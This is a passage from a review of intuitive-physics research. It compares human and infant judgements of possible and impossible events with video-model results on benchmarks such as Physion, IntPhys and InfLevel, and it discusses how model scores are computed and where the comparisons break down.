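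| Drop | Objects fall and bounce | 74.4% |
| Dominoes | One object knocks over the next | 69.3% |
| Drape | Cloth falls over objects | 67.8% |
| Link | Some objects are attached to others | 64.3% |

Half the clips in each scenario end in contact, so guessing would score 50%. People do well when they have to extend a visible path, and much worse when the answer depends on a chain of events or on whether two things are joined. In the clips that most people get wrong, often either something important is hidden behind another object or a tiny change in the starting position would reverse the outcome. In Li and colleagues' reanalysis, people averaged 30.7% on the clips that fewer than half of them judged correctly.

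### How surprising, when and why

People react very differently to a ball that vanishes and a ball that arrives a little too soon, but a yes-or-no answer would record both as equally impossible. In *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019) built eight scenarios inspired by infant experiments, each with a violation and one or more matched controls. Sixty adults watched the clips and rated how surprising the events were on a slider from 0 to 100. Because some people use only one end of a slider, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings before combining them.

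The same group then studied when people were surprised and why. In *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2020) had 60 people press a key whenever something surprising happened, and 95 people choose explanations from a list, such as an object teleporting or passing through another object. The scenarios came in 64 versions with different objects, and in every version people found the violation more surprising than the controls by all three measures.

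The measures also ranked the clips in much the same order. Across all clips they correlated at 0.94 to 0.96, though much of that reflects the easy contrast between possible and impossible events. Among the violations alone, the correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.82. People were most surprised when an object appeared from nowhere or vanished, and least surprised when one passed behind a wide screen and came out the other side too quickly, although no ordinary motion could have got it there that fast. Because surprise does not exactly match impossibility, a researcher who uses a single cut-off to sort ratings into "possible" and "impossible" will misclassify some events.

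People also revise their view of what happened. In one scenario, an object goes behind a screen, an identical one comes out from behind a second screen some distance away, and both screens then drop to show a single object. Most people pressed the key only at the end, as if they had assumed there were two objects and one had gone missing. Yet in 71% of the explanations, people said the object had teleported, which would have to have happened before the screens dropped. In another scenario, a screen swings back through a solid object and then returns to reveal it unharmed. People marked more than one surprise in 56% of the timed responses, but described more than one in only 23% of the explanations.

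People's key presses are the natural comparison for a model's surprise score that changes from frame to frame, while their slider ratings suit a single score for the whole clip.

One such model is ADEPT, from the 2019 paper. It turns each object in the video into a rough egg shape, keeps many guesses about where the objects are, and uses a physics engine to move each guess forward in time. It also allows a very small chance that an object appears, vanishes or changes speed for no reason, so that it can recover after a violation. Its surprise score is high when the next image is improbable under all its guesses. ADEPT ranked the violation above the control in 79% of comparisons and was above chance in all eight scenarios. Three networks that did not represent objects averaged between 47% and 63%. In the follow-up, ADEPT's score could also predict how people's surprise built up during a clip.

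One objection is that the scenarios came from research on infants, while the ratings came from adults. In the meta-review published with the paper, NeurIPS (2019) asked for more justification on this point. Adults know about conjuring tricks and computer graphics, and an explanation such as "teleporting" depends on ideas that no infant has.

### Mistakes that people share

Some human errors come from inattention or bad viewing angles, but others appear even when people have all the information they need. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball travels in a straight line once it leaves the tube, but many students drew a path that kept curving. In *Intuitive Physics*, McCloskey, Washburn and Felch (1983) studied a related belief about a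 ball dropped by someone who is walking. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed and lands ahead of the point where the walker let go, but many people think it will fall straight down. The researchers traced this mistake to an illusion of perspective, in which the ball appears to fall straight down when seen against the moving walker.

These results may reflect how people draw and explain events more than how they watch them. Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, found that people drew wrong and idiosyncratic paths for a flying ball, yet did well when they had to catch the ball or release it to hit a target. A test like Physion, in which people watch moving objects and make a quick prediction, is closer to catching than to drawing. So if a model produces a textbook misconception in words, that doesn't show that its vision works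 like people's.

The conjunction error is harder to dismiss because people make it when predicting what will happen in clips. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed people short videos of physical scenes and asked how likely it was that one event would happen, or that two events would both happen. People consistently rated the pair as more likely than one of its parts. This is logically impossible, because whenever both events happen, each one happens.

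It is also a serious problem for the idea that people simulate what comes next. Suppose somebody mentally runs a scene ten times, and the block falls in six of the runs. In four of those six, a ball hits it first. However noisy the runs are, "the ball hits the block and the block falls" can't happen more often than "the block falls". Random variation between judgements could occasionally reverse the order, but not consistently.

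Defenders of simulation have three replies, each explaining different errors. One is that noise explains the errors on finely balanced scenes. A viewer who is slightly unsure where the objects are will predict the usual outcome and miss a rare one, as in Battaglia and colleagues' towers. Bear and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the hard Physion clips, where simulators given exact positions did not make the same mistakes as people.

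To explain the conjunction error, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. Asked whether the block will fall, a person may leave out the ball, so nothing knocks the block over. Asked whether the ball will hit the block and the block will fall, the same person includes the ball and simulates the fall. Because the two answers come from different simulations, the person can judge both events together to be more likely than the fall alone. The model closely fitted people's judgements on a set of scenes that extended the original ones. The weakness of this explanation is that researchers could account for almost any error by deciding afterwards which objects a person left out, so they need to specify what counts as relevant before they see the answers.

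The third reply is that people have a limited capacity to imagine motion. In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Balaban and Ullman asked people to imagine how animated objects would keep moving and say when the objects would hit the ground. People did much worse with two objects than with one, but not when they could watch the motion. This fits the low human scores on dominoes and the near-chance performance on IntPhys when moving objects went behind a screen.

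### The correct answer and the human answer

The choice between correct physics and human-like physics hardly matters on *IntPhys 2*, because the majority answer is correct on 96% of the clips. It matters more on Physion, where the majority is wrong on about a fifth of the clips, by the rough estimate above. A model that scored perfectly on either correctness or agreement with the majority would therefore score only about 79% on the other.

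Whether a system should match the correct answer or human judgements depends on its use. A robot stacking plates needs the correct answer, but a scientific model of perception needs to match human judgements, as does a system that has to anticipate what a pedestrian expects a rolling ball to do. Riochet and colleagues suggest that human scores can serve as a second standard, alongside the true answer, for systems meant to model human perception.

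The human judgement that a model should match is also a matter of degree. If 60% of people say that two objects will touch, a human-like model should be unsure, and one that confidently answers "yes" agrees with the majority but misses how divided people are. With about 100 raters per clip, Physion can estimate such a percentage to within about ten points. Three raters can only produce 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is enough to check that the clips are fair but not to compare errors in detail. A team that wants to make that comparison should plan for dozens of raters per clip from the start, and can save money by using fewer clips.

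### Guidance on human baselines

AI researchers have begun to set standards for human scores, though mostly for other kinds of test. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines and provides a reporting checklist. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Just over half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit.

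Advice on collecting human judgements overlaps a good deal. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, examples and answer format as the AI system, and using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The schooling requirement makes sense for tests of learned knowledge, but people probably don't need that schooling to notice a ball passing through a brick. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for the number of participants, a measure of uncertainty, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. Kang and colleagues would add viewing time, image size, the number of people per item and how well those people agreed.

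*Physion* meets these standards well, as Bear and colleagues report the sample, pay, timing, exclusions and spread of human scores. *IntPhys 2* does less well because it gives a human score without the number of raters, their agreement or a range of uncertainty. If everyone judged all 96 clips, the ratings would have required about 44 people. Even so, both benchmarks would probably earn full marks on the relevant item in *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring scheme for benchmarks, which gives its top score for stating human performance and explaining how the researchers obtained it. Such a checklist can identify a missing baseline, but it can't show whether a reported baseline is a fair comparison for the model.

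It is also hard to test people and models under the same conditions when using video. People see every frame, remember the last clip and get tired, while many models receive only a sample of frames and process each clip separately. When Bordes and colleagues tested vision-language models that could not take in ten example videos, they wrote longer instructions instead, and then reported each model's best run rather than a majority vote. Reporting the best run raises the models' scores, just as majority voting raises the human score, but we can't measure whether the two effects cancel out. A cleaner design would compare the average person with the average model run, and the human majority vote with a majority vote of the same number of model runs.

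## Comparing machines with infants

Infants can't tell a researcher whether an event looks possible, as adults can, so psychologists time how long an infant looks at it. This method, called violation of expectation, compares the reaction to an impossible event with the reaction to a matched possible one. The design of the plausibility tests for video models comes from this method, and some researchers also compare the models with infants themselves.

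### How researchers test infants

In a typical session, the infant sits on a parent's lap and faces a small stage or a screen. In *Better Together*, a study of what 14-month-olds expect of people who cooperate, caregivers wore darkened glasses so that they could not see the films. Each infant saw eight test films, and the last frame of each stayed on screen until the infant looked away for more than two seconds or had looked for 30 seconds in total.

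Most studies start with familiarisation, in which the infant watches a simpler version of the event. In the strictest form, called habituation, the experimenter repeats it until the infant's looking time drops to a preset level. Each infant then sees both a possible and an impossible event, or separate groups see one each. Researchers compare the looking times and also run a control condition with the same movements but no violation. If infants look longer at the impossible event than at the possible one, but show no such difference in the control condition, the researchers conclude that the infants expected something else to happen.

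The classic example is the rotating-screen study by Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985). The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had noticed that infants younger than eight or nine months rarely search for an object they have just watched someone hide, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. But a young infant might know where the object is and lack the coordination to get it, so Baillargeon and her colleagues wanted a test that required no reaching.

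*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) describes an experiment in which infants aged 5.5 months first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenter then put a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there.

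The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though it repeated the movement they had just grown used to and the possible event showed a new one. A simple preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the possible event. When the box stood outside the screen's path, the difference disappeared. In 1987, Baillargeon found the same result in 4.5-month-olds, but among 3.5-month-olds only in those who had habituated quickly.

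The study tests two principles together, because an infant has to expect both that the hidden box still exists (permanence) and that the screen can't pass through it (solidity). Later studies tested many other events. The ages below come from Margoni and colleagues' review.

| Age in months | An event that infants look at for longer |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | An object goes behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap |
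| 2.5 | An object rolls through an obstacle behind a screen |
| 3.5 | A tall object disappears behind a short screen |
| 4.5 | A box stays in mid-air after a hand lets go of it |
| 4.5 to 5 | An object changes shape behind a screen |
| 6.5 | A box stays up with only a small part of its base on a platform |
| 7.5 | An object changes pattern while out of view |
| 7.5 | A tall object disappears inside a short container |
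| 11 | A small cylinder knocks a toy farther than a medium-sized one did |
| 11.5 | An object changes colour while out of view |

The age at which infants apply a physical principle depends on the event. At 3.5 months they notice that a tall object should stick out above a short screen, but they do not notice the same for a short container until 7.5 months, a short cover until 12 months, or a short tube until 14 months. Margoni and colleagues think that infants know all along that objects keep their height, but must learn to take note of height in each kind of event. Researchers who claim that a model has reached "infant level" on permanence therefore need to specify the event.

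Infants also have some wrong expectations. At 7.5 months they look longer when a box balances on a narrow support under the middle third of its base, although a real box would balance there. They seem to use a rule that at least half of the base needs support. A model that matched these infants exactly would lose marks on a test of correct physics.

### What longer looking means

Margoni and colleagues defend the conceptual reading, on which infants look longer because the event contradicts what they expected and they are trying to explain it. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which a hint removes the effect. In one, 5.5-month-olds watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window in its upper half. A tall rabbit should have appeared in the window, and infants looked longer when it didn't than when a rabbit too short to reach the window passed behind the screen. Other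 infants first saw two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen. They looked equally long at both events, presumably because they worked out that one rabbit had stopped before the window and the other had come out at the far side. Both groups saw the same test events, so a preference for some visual feature can't easily explain the difference.

Paulus (2022) argues in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that infant psychology should stop relying on this method. He objects to inferring surprise from longer looking, because people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust. He also objects to inferring knowledge of a particular rule from surprise, because an infant could be surprised for many other reasons. He cites a computer model by Schöner and Thelen (2006) that reproduced the rotating-screen results using only processes that build up and damp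 down a response to what is in view. The model has no concept of an object, yet it also predicted some puzzling effects of the order in which infants saw the events.

A simpler version of this objection is that infants were still taking in the full swing of the screen and so preferred to see it again. Margoni and colleagues make the good point that infants who were still taking in the movement should have preferred it most, but the 3.5-month-olds who failed to habituate looked equally at the two events. Schöner and Thelen's model is harder to rule out, because small changes in timing or in the number of trials can change its predictions.

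Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply to Paulus in *Great expectations* with evidence that does not depend on looking time. After seeing a toy car apparently roll through a wall, infants chose to explore that car over a new toy, and tended to bang it. If an object had seemed to float, they tended to drop it. Their interest in the car went away when researchers showed them a hole in the wall. In another experiment, when infants saw one object where there should have been two, their brain activity showed a pattern associated with detecting errors. These findings make a purely visual explanation unlikely. But infants who can bang and drop toys on purpose are well past three months old, so the exploration studies provide less evidence about the youngest ages in the table.

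The evidence is mixed on whether infants treat an impossible event differently from one that is merely new. OneNeuro (2024), a neuroscience group at Johns Hopkins University, describes a meta-analysis of about 20 years of studies that had measured both reactions. Different factors predicted how long infants looked at violations and how long they looked at novelties, which suggests two separate responses. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, found that six-month-olds looked longer both when they saw a new object and when someone had secretly switched the object. The infants showed more social looking after the secret switch, so they apparently noticed a difference that looking time, the usual measure, did not detect.

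Studies that measure pupil size give less encouraging results. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used the same procedure for both ages. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* also measured pupil responses, in infants aged nine to ten months. These negative results raise doubts about the claim that infants keep track of hidden objects from 2.5 months.

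Defenders can reply that some measures demand more of infants than others. Young infants may fail to search for a hidden toy because they can't yet remember it and plan a reach at the same time, even though they can do either alone. Paulus answers that the claim becomes impossible to disprove if researchers can dismiss every failure in this way. His objection is reasonable, but this explanation for search failures can at least be tested, because it predicts that infants will do better when the reach is easier. The case for real physical expectations looks strong by about the end of the first year. It rests much more on looking time in the first few months, which is the relevant period when people compare a model with a three-month-old.

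### Why "as good as a three-month-old" is hard to establish

The first difficulty is that infants don't have a score. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), a test of how machines understand the goals and actions of others, explains that no measure would put infants' performance at 100%. Researchers compare a group's looking times between events and test whether the difference is statistically reliable. If it is, they conclude that infants in general have the expectation being tested.

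Suppose we simplify this by counting how many infants look longer at the impossible event. With 20 infants, 15 would be enough to rule out chance by the usual standard. But we can't conclude that the infants were "75% accurate", because all 20 may have had the expectation and five were distracted by a noise, or only some of them may have had it.

A model that picked the impossible clip in 52% of 5,000 independent pairs would be reliably above chance, so it would "have the expectation" by the standard used for infants, although it would be close to useless by the usual standard for machines. A model can therefore pass or fail a comparison with infants depending on which field's standard the researcher chooses.

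More trials per infant would help, but infants tire and lose interest. In *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events*, each infant saw three physical events, each with one possible and one impossible ending. The researchers tested over Zoom and, because infants at home were easily distracted, measured looking for only ten seconds per ending. Margoni and colleagues warn that infants who see too many similar trials start to process them superficially and miss the violation.

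Each infant provides too little data for researchers to rank violations by how surprising they are. Margoni and colleagues say that if the difference in looking time is twice as large in one study as in another, that does not make the violation twice as surprising. The ages in the table can't serve as a difficulty scale either, because they partly reflect how well each experiment suited its infants. A model produces a surprise score for every clip, so researchers can rank thousands of clips, but they can't check most of that ranking against infant data.

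The events usually differ as well. Many infant studies use real objects on a stage, while models are mostly tested on rendered clips. Showing those clips to infants might not be fair, because young infants are poor at judging depth in flat images. In a study of whether infants expect a character to take the shortest path, six-month-olds failed with one set of animations, but infants of about that age succeeded in a later study with better depth cues. Researchers have mostly borrowed the designs of infant experiments for machines without testing infants and machines on identical clips. InfLevel comes close in that the infant researcher Renée Baillargeon helped to create it and its laboratory clips are filmed.

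An infant's looking time and a machine's surprise score would not measure quite the same thing, even for the same clips. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* raises the question of whether longer looking shows only that infants detected something surprising, or also that they wanted to explore and explain it. A surprise score could correspond to the detection but not to the wish to explain.

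A more modest comparison could still be useful. Researchers could film a few classic infant experiments, including their control conditions, and test whether a model shows the same pattern as infants. In the rotating-screen experiment, the model's surprise score should be higher for the full swing than for the shorter one when the box is in the way, and this difference should disappear when the box stands to one side. The rabbit experiment would be harder because the model would have to remember the second rabbit. Passing these tests would show that the model reacts to the same changes as infants, which is more informative than assigning it an age.

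Adults could also provide a link between machines and infants. Margoni and colleagues cite a survey in which adults rated drawings of violations from infant studies. Adults found the violations that infants detect early, such as an object passing through a barrier, more interesting than those infants detect late, such as a tall object vanishing in a short container. This gives some support to using adult ratings for infant-style clips, as Smith and colleagues did with ADEPT, although adults' ratings may match the order in which infants detect violations for different reasons.

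### PLATO: learning physics with objects built in

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used infant research to design both their model, PLATO, and its test. Many infant researchers think that even very young infants see a scene as a set of separate objects. The team built this assumption into PLATO and let it learn how objects behave.

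PLATO has two parts. One turns the pixels belonging to each object into a short list of numbers, and the other predicts how each object's numbers will change, given what all the objects have done so far. The researchers supplied masks showing which pixels belonged to which object, so PLATO did not have to find the objects itself. They trained it on rendered videos of ordinary, physically possible events, then compared its prediction errors on matched possible and impossible clips.

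The researchers also trained "flat" models that represented the whole image at once instead of dividing it into objects. PLATO's prediction errors were reliably higher for impossible events than for possible ones, while the flat models did much worse. PLATO showed this difference after as little as 28 hours of video. The result supports the idea that dividing a scene into objects makes physics much easier to learn. It does not show that the ability to do this has to be innate, because a system might learn to find objects first and then learn their physics.

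The 28 hours of training video are also less impressive beside an infant's experience than they sound. The training and test videos showed similar simple rendered scenes, and the masks picked out the objects for the model, which is a large part of the problem. An infant has to pick out a cup on a crowded table, in changing light, while being carried past it.

In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) later tested V-JEPA models on Physical Concepts, the clips released with PLATO. These models get no masks and have no separate slots for objects.

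### What a model learned from 128 hours of video

V-JEPA bears on a long-standing debate about where people's physical expectations come from. According to the core-knowledge hypothesis, humans have innate or early-developing systems for representing objects, space, number and other basic features of the world, which give infants a head start in learning physics. The alternative is that a general ability to learn from experience is enough. Garrido and colleagues argue that V-JEPA supports the alternative, because it gives higher surprise scores to many impossible events than to possible ones, even though researchers gave it no information about what an object is.

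To find out how much video this takes, they retrained the model on smaller and smaller samples of HowTo100M, a collection of online tutorials on tasks such as cooking. The full collection has about 15 years of video, and the smallest sample was 0.1% of it, or 128 hours. A model trained on that sample still picked the impossible clip in more than 70% of IntPhys pairs for every principle tested.

An infant who is awake for nine hours a day sees 128 hours of the world in about two weeks and nearly 700 hours by the age of 2.5 months, so 128 hours of different video does not seem unrealistic. But Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same for every sample, equivalent to 30 years of video. The model therefore saw the same 128 hours about 2,000 times, which no infant does. The experiment shows that the training video can have little variety if it is repeated very many times.

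The content of the videos seems to matter more than their number. When trained only on Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people doing things such as throwing an object, the model performed close to chance. It did better with Kinetics, a set of clips of activities such as basketball, and best with the tutorials. The sets differ in size, but using fewer tutorials made little difference, so size probably isn't the main reason for these results.

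The exact training task mattered surprisingly little. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points, although the same change had lowered the score for recognising activities in video by about 20. Hiding the end of each clip, which made the model practise predicting the future, slightly lowered the IntPhys score. A small version of the model with 115 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) still scored over 85%.

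Resting the argument on these scores is a serious problem because they all come from the original IntPhys clips, which contain a telltale change in image noise. Villar-Corrales and colleagues' model scored nearly 29 points lower when that clue was removed, and a fall of that size would reduce a model in the low 70s to chance. Untrained networks scored only 51% to 52% on the original clips, so the clue doesn't help every network, but a trained one may have become sensitive to it. The 128-hour experiment needs repeating on the repaired clips before anyone relies on it.

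Other clips give the claim some independent support, but only for certain principles. In both GRASP and InfLevel, a V-JEPA model trained on the full tutorial collection beat untrained networks on object permanence but did not reliably beat them on solidity. Solidity is among the first expectations to appear in the table of infant ages, at 2.5 months, so the model does not seem to learn the principles in the same order as infants. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions and similar contacts may be too rare in the training videos, that the model sees too few frames per second, or that a learner may need to handle objects to understand how they interact.

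If the result holds up, it shows that a system can acquire some physical expectations without anyone building in objects or rules. That counts against the strong claim that no learner could do so without core knowledge. It leaves open whether infants learn this way, since different systems can acquire the same ability by different means. The argument also does not yet cover solidity, which V-JEPA has not clearly learned. Solidity is one of the principles for which infant researchers most often propose an innate basis.

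### Training on what children see

Online tutorials are odd training data for a machine that will be compared with a child, because an adult has framed the shot, held the camera fairly still and put the important object in the middle. Garrido and colleagues themselves suggested training on video that resembles what infants see.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras that three young children wore on their heads for about two hours a week. SAYCam has 472 hours of video, recorded when the children were between 6 and 32 months old. The researchers tested the model on *IntPhys 2*, together with three others.

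| Model | Training video | Score on *IntPhys 2* |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.7 million hours, mostly filmed by onlookers | 52% |
| VideoMAE, a pixel-prediction model | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |

All four scores are within the range that guessing would produce on this set. They are also slightly inflated, because for each condition Su and colleagues used whichever length of preceding video gave the model its best result. The scores are therefore not evidence that the child-view model had even limited success on this test, or that training on tutorials taught a model more than training on head-camera video.

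The 54% in the last row is the score of the same 128-hour model that Garrido and colleagues had trained. The model scored more than 70% on the plain scenes of IntPhys, but that success did not carry over to the more realistic scenes of *IntPhys 2*. This is another reason to doubt that 128 hours of video taught it general expectations about objects.

Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and that models may also need information about actions and movement. They could be right, but their experiment provides little evidence for this. A model trained on over 1.7 million hours also scored near chance, so the test was too hard for this whole family of models when scored this way, and the results can't be used to determine which training data are better.

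The SAYCam model also got far less training than the others. Xu and Cai worked out from the released model that it had processed the equivalent of about 260 hours of video, compared with 30 years for the 128-hour tutorial model. Su and colleagues had shortened the training to avoid overfitting such a small data set. The two models therefore differ in both training videos and length of training, and comparing them can't separate the effects.

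The child-view model seems to do better on easier clips. In Xu and Cai's tests on Physical Concepts, it picked the impossible clip in about 80% of pairs for continuity. But when they counted only the prediction error in the part of the picture where the violation happened, its score dropped to 54%, so much of its apparent success came from errors elsewhere in the scene. The 80% is also a rough figure, because the test had only 150 pairs across five principles. A similar model that Xu and Cai trained on BabyView, a larger collection of head-camera video, scored near chance on the same clips.

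SAYCam is also limited as a test of how infants learn physics because its recordings start too late. By six months, according to looking-time studies, infants already expect hidden objects to persist, solid objects to block each other and unsupported objects to fall, so video from before then would matter most. Even after six months, two hours a week is a tiny share of what a child sees, and the camera doesn't record what the child feels when pushing a cup or dropping a spoon.

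A model's failure on this data is therefore compatible with almost any view of innateness. Children might have core knowledge that the model lacks, or they might learn from much more visual experience or from handling objects. The model might also have learned something that the test failed to detect. Su and colleagues' result would support core knowledge only if a model with a built-in representation of objects learned from the same recordings and passed the same test.

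In a useful experiment, researchers would train two models with built-in objects and two without. One model of each kind would learn from head-camera video and the other from an equal amount of online video, all with the same number of training steps. The researchers would then test all four on the repaired IntPhys clips. If only the models with built-in objects succeeded, the case for some kind of head start would be stronger.

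Such a case would still apply only to these machines. Margoni and colleagues stress that the looking-time method doesn't show where an expectation comes from, and even a 2.5-month-old has had hundreds of hours to learn. Experiments on animals can control early experience in ways that research on human infants can't, and Garrido and colleagues list work on chicks among the evidence that people cite for core knowledge. A newly hatched chick raised without ever seeing one object pass behind another is a better test of what a brain knows without practice than any model trained on video.

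## Getting an answer from a model and checking what it measures

Researchers have to infer a video model's expectations indirectly, as psychologists infer an infant's expectations from looking time. V-JEPA, for example, outputs long lists of numbers, and researchers must decide how to get an answer from them. The usual methods for testing models are a surprise score, a trained probe, a likelihood comparison and a typed question. On the same clips, a model can score better than people by one method and much worse by another.

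### Surprise scores

To compute a surprise score, researchers slide a short window along the clip. The model sees the first part of each window (the context) and predicts the rest (the target). For a window that starts at frame *t*, Garrido and colleagues calculate

surprise(*t*) = ‖ *p*(*f*(context)) − *g*(target) ‖

The encoder *f* turns the context into features, and the predictor *p* uses them to predict the features of the target, the frames that come next. A second encoder, *g*, computes the actual features of those frames. The bars stand for the distance between the predicted and actual features, which is the sum of their absolute differences. For VideoMAEv2, *g* returns the pixels unchanged.

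On IntPhys, each window has 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, or about two seconds, and a new window starts every two frames. A 50-frame clip therefore produces 18 scores, one per window. Researchers summarise these scores by their mean or their maximum.

Mean surprise works well for matched pairs of clips. Suppose a ball rolls into view in both clips and later vanishes in one of them. The ball's arrival is hard to predict, but it raises surprise equally in both clips, so its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one mean from the other. A single clip has no partner to subtract, so a busy clip of ordinary events can have a higher mean than a quiet clip in which something impossible happens. The highest score is a better guide for single clips because it depends less on how busy the rest of the clip is.

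For object permanence, Garrido and colleagues found that an impossible clip's mean surprise was about 0.008 higher than its possible partner's. Surprise varied by more than that among clips of the same kind, with standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.016. The table shows how this variation affects the error rate of their largest V-JEPA model on the private IntPhys permanence clips, where guessing would give 50%.

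| | Matched clips | Single clips |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, mean surprise | 0.3% | 38.3% |
| V-JEPA, highest surprise | 4.4% | 19.2% |
| People | 12.5% | 24% |

V-JEPA's single-clip error is the chance that a random possible clip gets a higher surprise score than a random impossible one, usually from a different scene. When scored by mean surprise, the model makes far fewer errors than people on matched clips and far more on single clips. The single-clip column is closer to the task people did, because they rated every clip alone and researchers compared the ratings within matched sets afterwards. The 0.3% error on matched clips also calls for caution, because these are the original IntPhys clips, with the telltale change in image noise, and such a faint clue matters most when the clips being compared are otherwise nearly identical.

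The result also depends on whether researchers measure the error in pixels or in a model's compressed codes. Bordes and colleagues tested Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia that predicts compressed codes and then turns them into pixels. Its surprise scores sorted about 85% of the IntPhys pairs correctly when they compared codes, but did no better than chance when they compared pixels. Pixel-prediction models such as VideoMAEv2 have usually done badly on these tests, perhaps partly because researchers measured their errors in pixels.

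If a model needs 40 frames of context before it makes its first prediction, the impossible event may already be over. For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes and colleagues let the context grow up to a maximum length, so that the model predicts every frame except the first. This changed current models' scores by only about a point in either direction, but it should matter more as models take in longer stretches of video.

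### Probes, likelihoods and typed questions

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's features and labels the clip impossible if the sum passes a cut-off. Researchers fit the weights on labelled clips. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues compared linear probes with two stronger kinds, a small neural network and an attentive probe. The attentive probe receives the features for each place and moment separately instead of an average over the whole clip.

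A stronger probe can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also learn more of the task from its own training, so its success is harder to attribute to the video model. Training any probe for plausibility also requires labelled impossible clips, which brings the risk of shortcuts described earlier. Researchers should put all the clips of a scene in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of training clips.

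Video generators offer another measure, the noise-removal error that *LikePhys* uses. In the usual form of the calculation, researchers add a known pattern of noise to the clip, have the generator estimate that pattern, and compute

error(clip) = average of ‖ estimated noise − added noise ‖²

over many patterns and strengths of noise. A generator that has learned the relevant physics should have a lower error on the valid clip than on its invalid partner. Both clips should get the same noise, so that luck in the draw does not decide the result.

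But noise can be easy to remove from a clip for reasons unrelated to physics, such as the clip having less fine movement. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) lists the *LikePhys* results of several generators by type of scene. On clips of a flag, five of the generators identified the invalid clip only 16% to 21% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. These generators usually had lower errors on the invalid clips, so something in those clips evidently made the noise easier to remove. A similar bias towards the valid clips in another type of scene would look like an understanding of physics.

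Vision-language models can answer questions directly, but their answers depend on more than their grasp of physics. Bordes and colleagues found that wording had a large effect, and that Qwen2.5-VL could not follow an instruction to reply with 1 or 0. Some models gave different answers to the same question about the same clip even with randomness set to zero. The Gemini models sampled one frame per second, so the researchers stretched the videos to give these models more frames. Most models performed worse as the number of frames rose.

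Refusals also affect the score. On Garrido and colleagues' two-clip question, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in about 10% to 15% of cases, for example by replying that both clips were plausible. The researchers counted these replies as errors. Replacing them with random guesses would have raised the score by five to seven points, since half the guesses would be right on average.

Researchers can sometimes work around the limits of an answer format by examining the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Garrido and colleagues compared the probabilities Qwen2-VL gave to "1" and "2" and found that they were often nearly equal. The model's poor score was therefore probably not due only to trouble putting a firm judgement into words.

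### How the test conditions differ from people's

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should separate performance from competence. Performance is what a system does in a particular test, and competence is what it knows. A model may fail a physics test because it never received the frames it needed, or pass one because the researchers gave it help that people did not get.

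| How the model's test differs from the human one | Likely effect on the model's score |
|---|---|
| The scoring compares two matched clips, while people rate one at a time | Raises it |
| Researchers choose the context length or frame rate on the test clips | Raises it |
| Researchers report the best of several runs | Raises it |
| A probe trains on labelled impossible clips, while people see only normal ones beforehand | Raises it |
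| The model receives only a few frames per second, or a few seconds at a time | Lowers it |
| The model misses an earlier event that the answer depends on | Lowers it |
| The model gets no practice clips | Lowers it |
| The model has to reply in a fixed format | Lowers it |

If the test conditions lower a model's score, a success is stronger evidence that the model has the ability being tested, and a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't. The opposite is true if the conditions raise the score.

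A model can fail InfLevel's gravity and solidity tests because it lacks information it needs. An opening scene shows the objects that the experimenter will use, including whether a cup has a bottom. Later the cup looks the same either way, and V-JEPA's window is too short to still include the opening scene. A near-chance score on those clips is therefore very weak evidence about the model's grasp of gravity. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the clips as though every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's score rose a lot. But the scores of untrained networks rose too, so the relabelled clips probably contain a shortcut.

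Limited memory can also explain poor results on *IntPhys 2*, at least for some models. The first V-JEPA did best with windows of 16 frames at six frames per second, which cover less than three seconds. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge that this makes most of the clips impossible to solve. V-JEPA 2 did best with 48 frames, or eight seconds, so limited memory is a weaker explanation for its score, which was still only slightly above chance.

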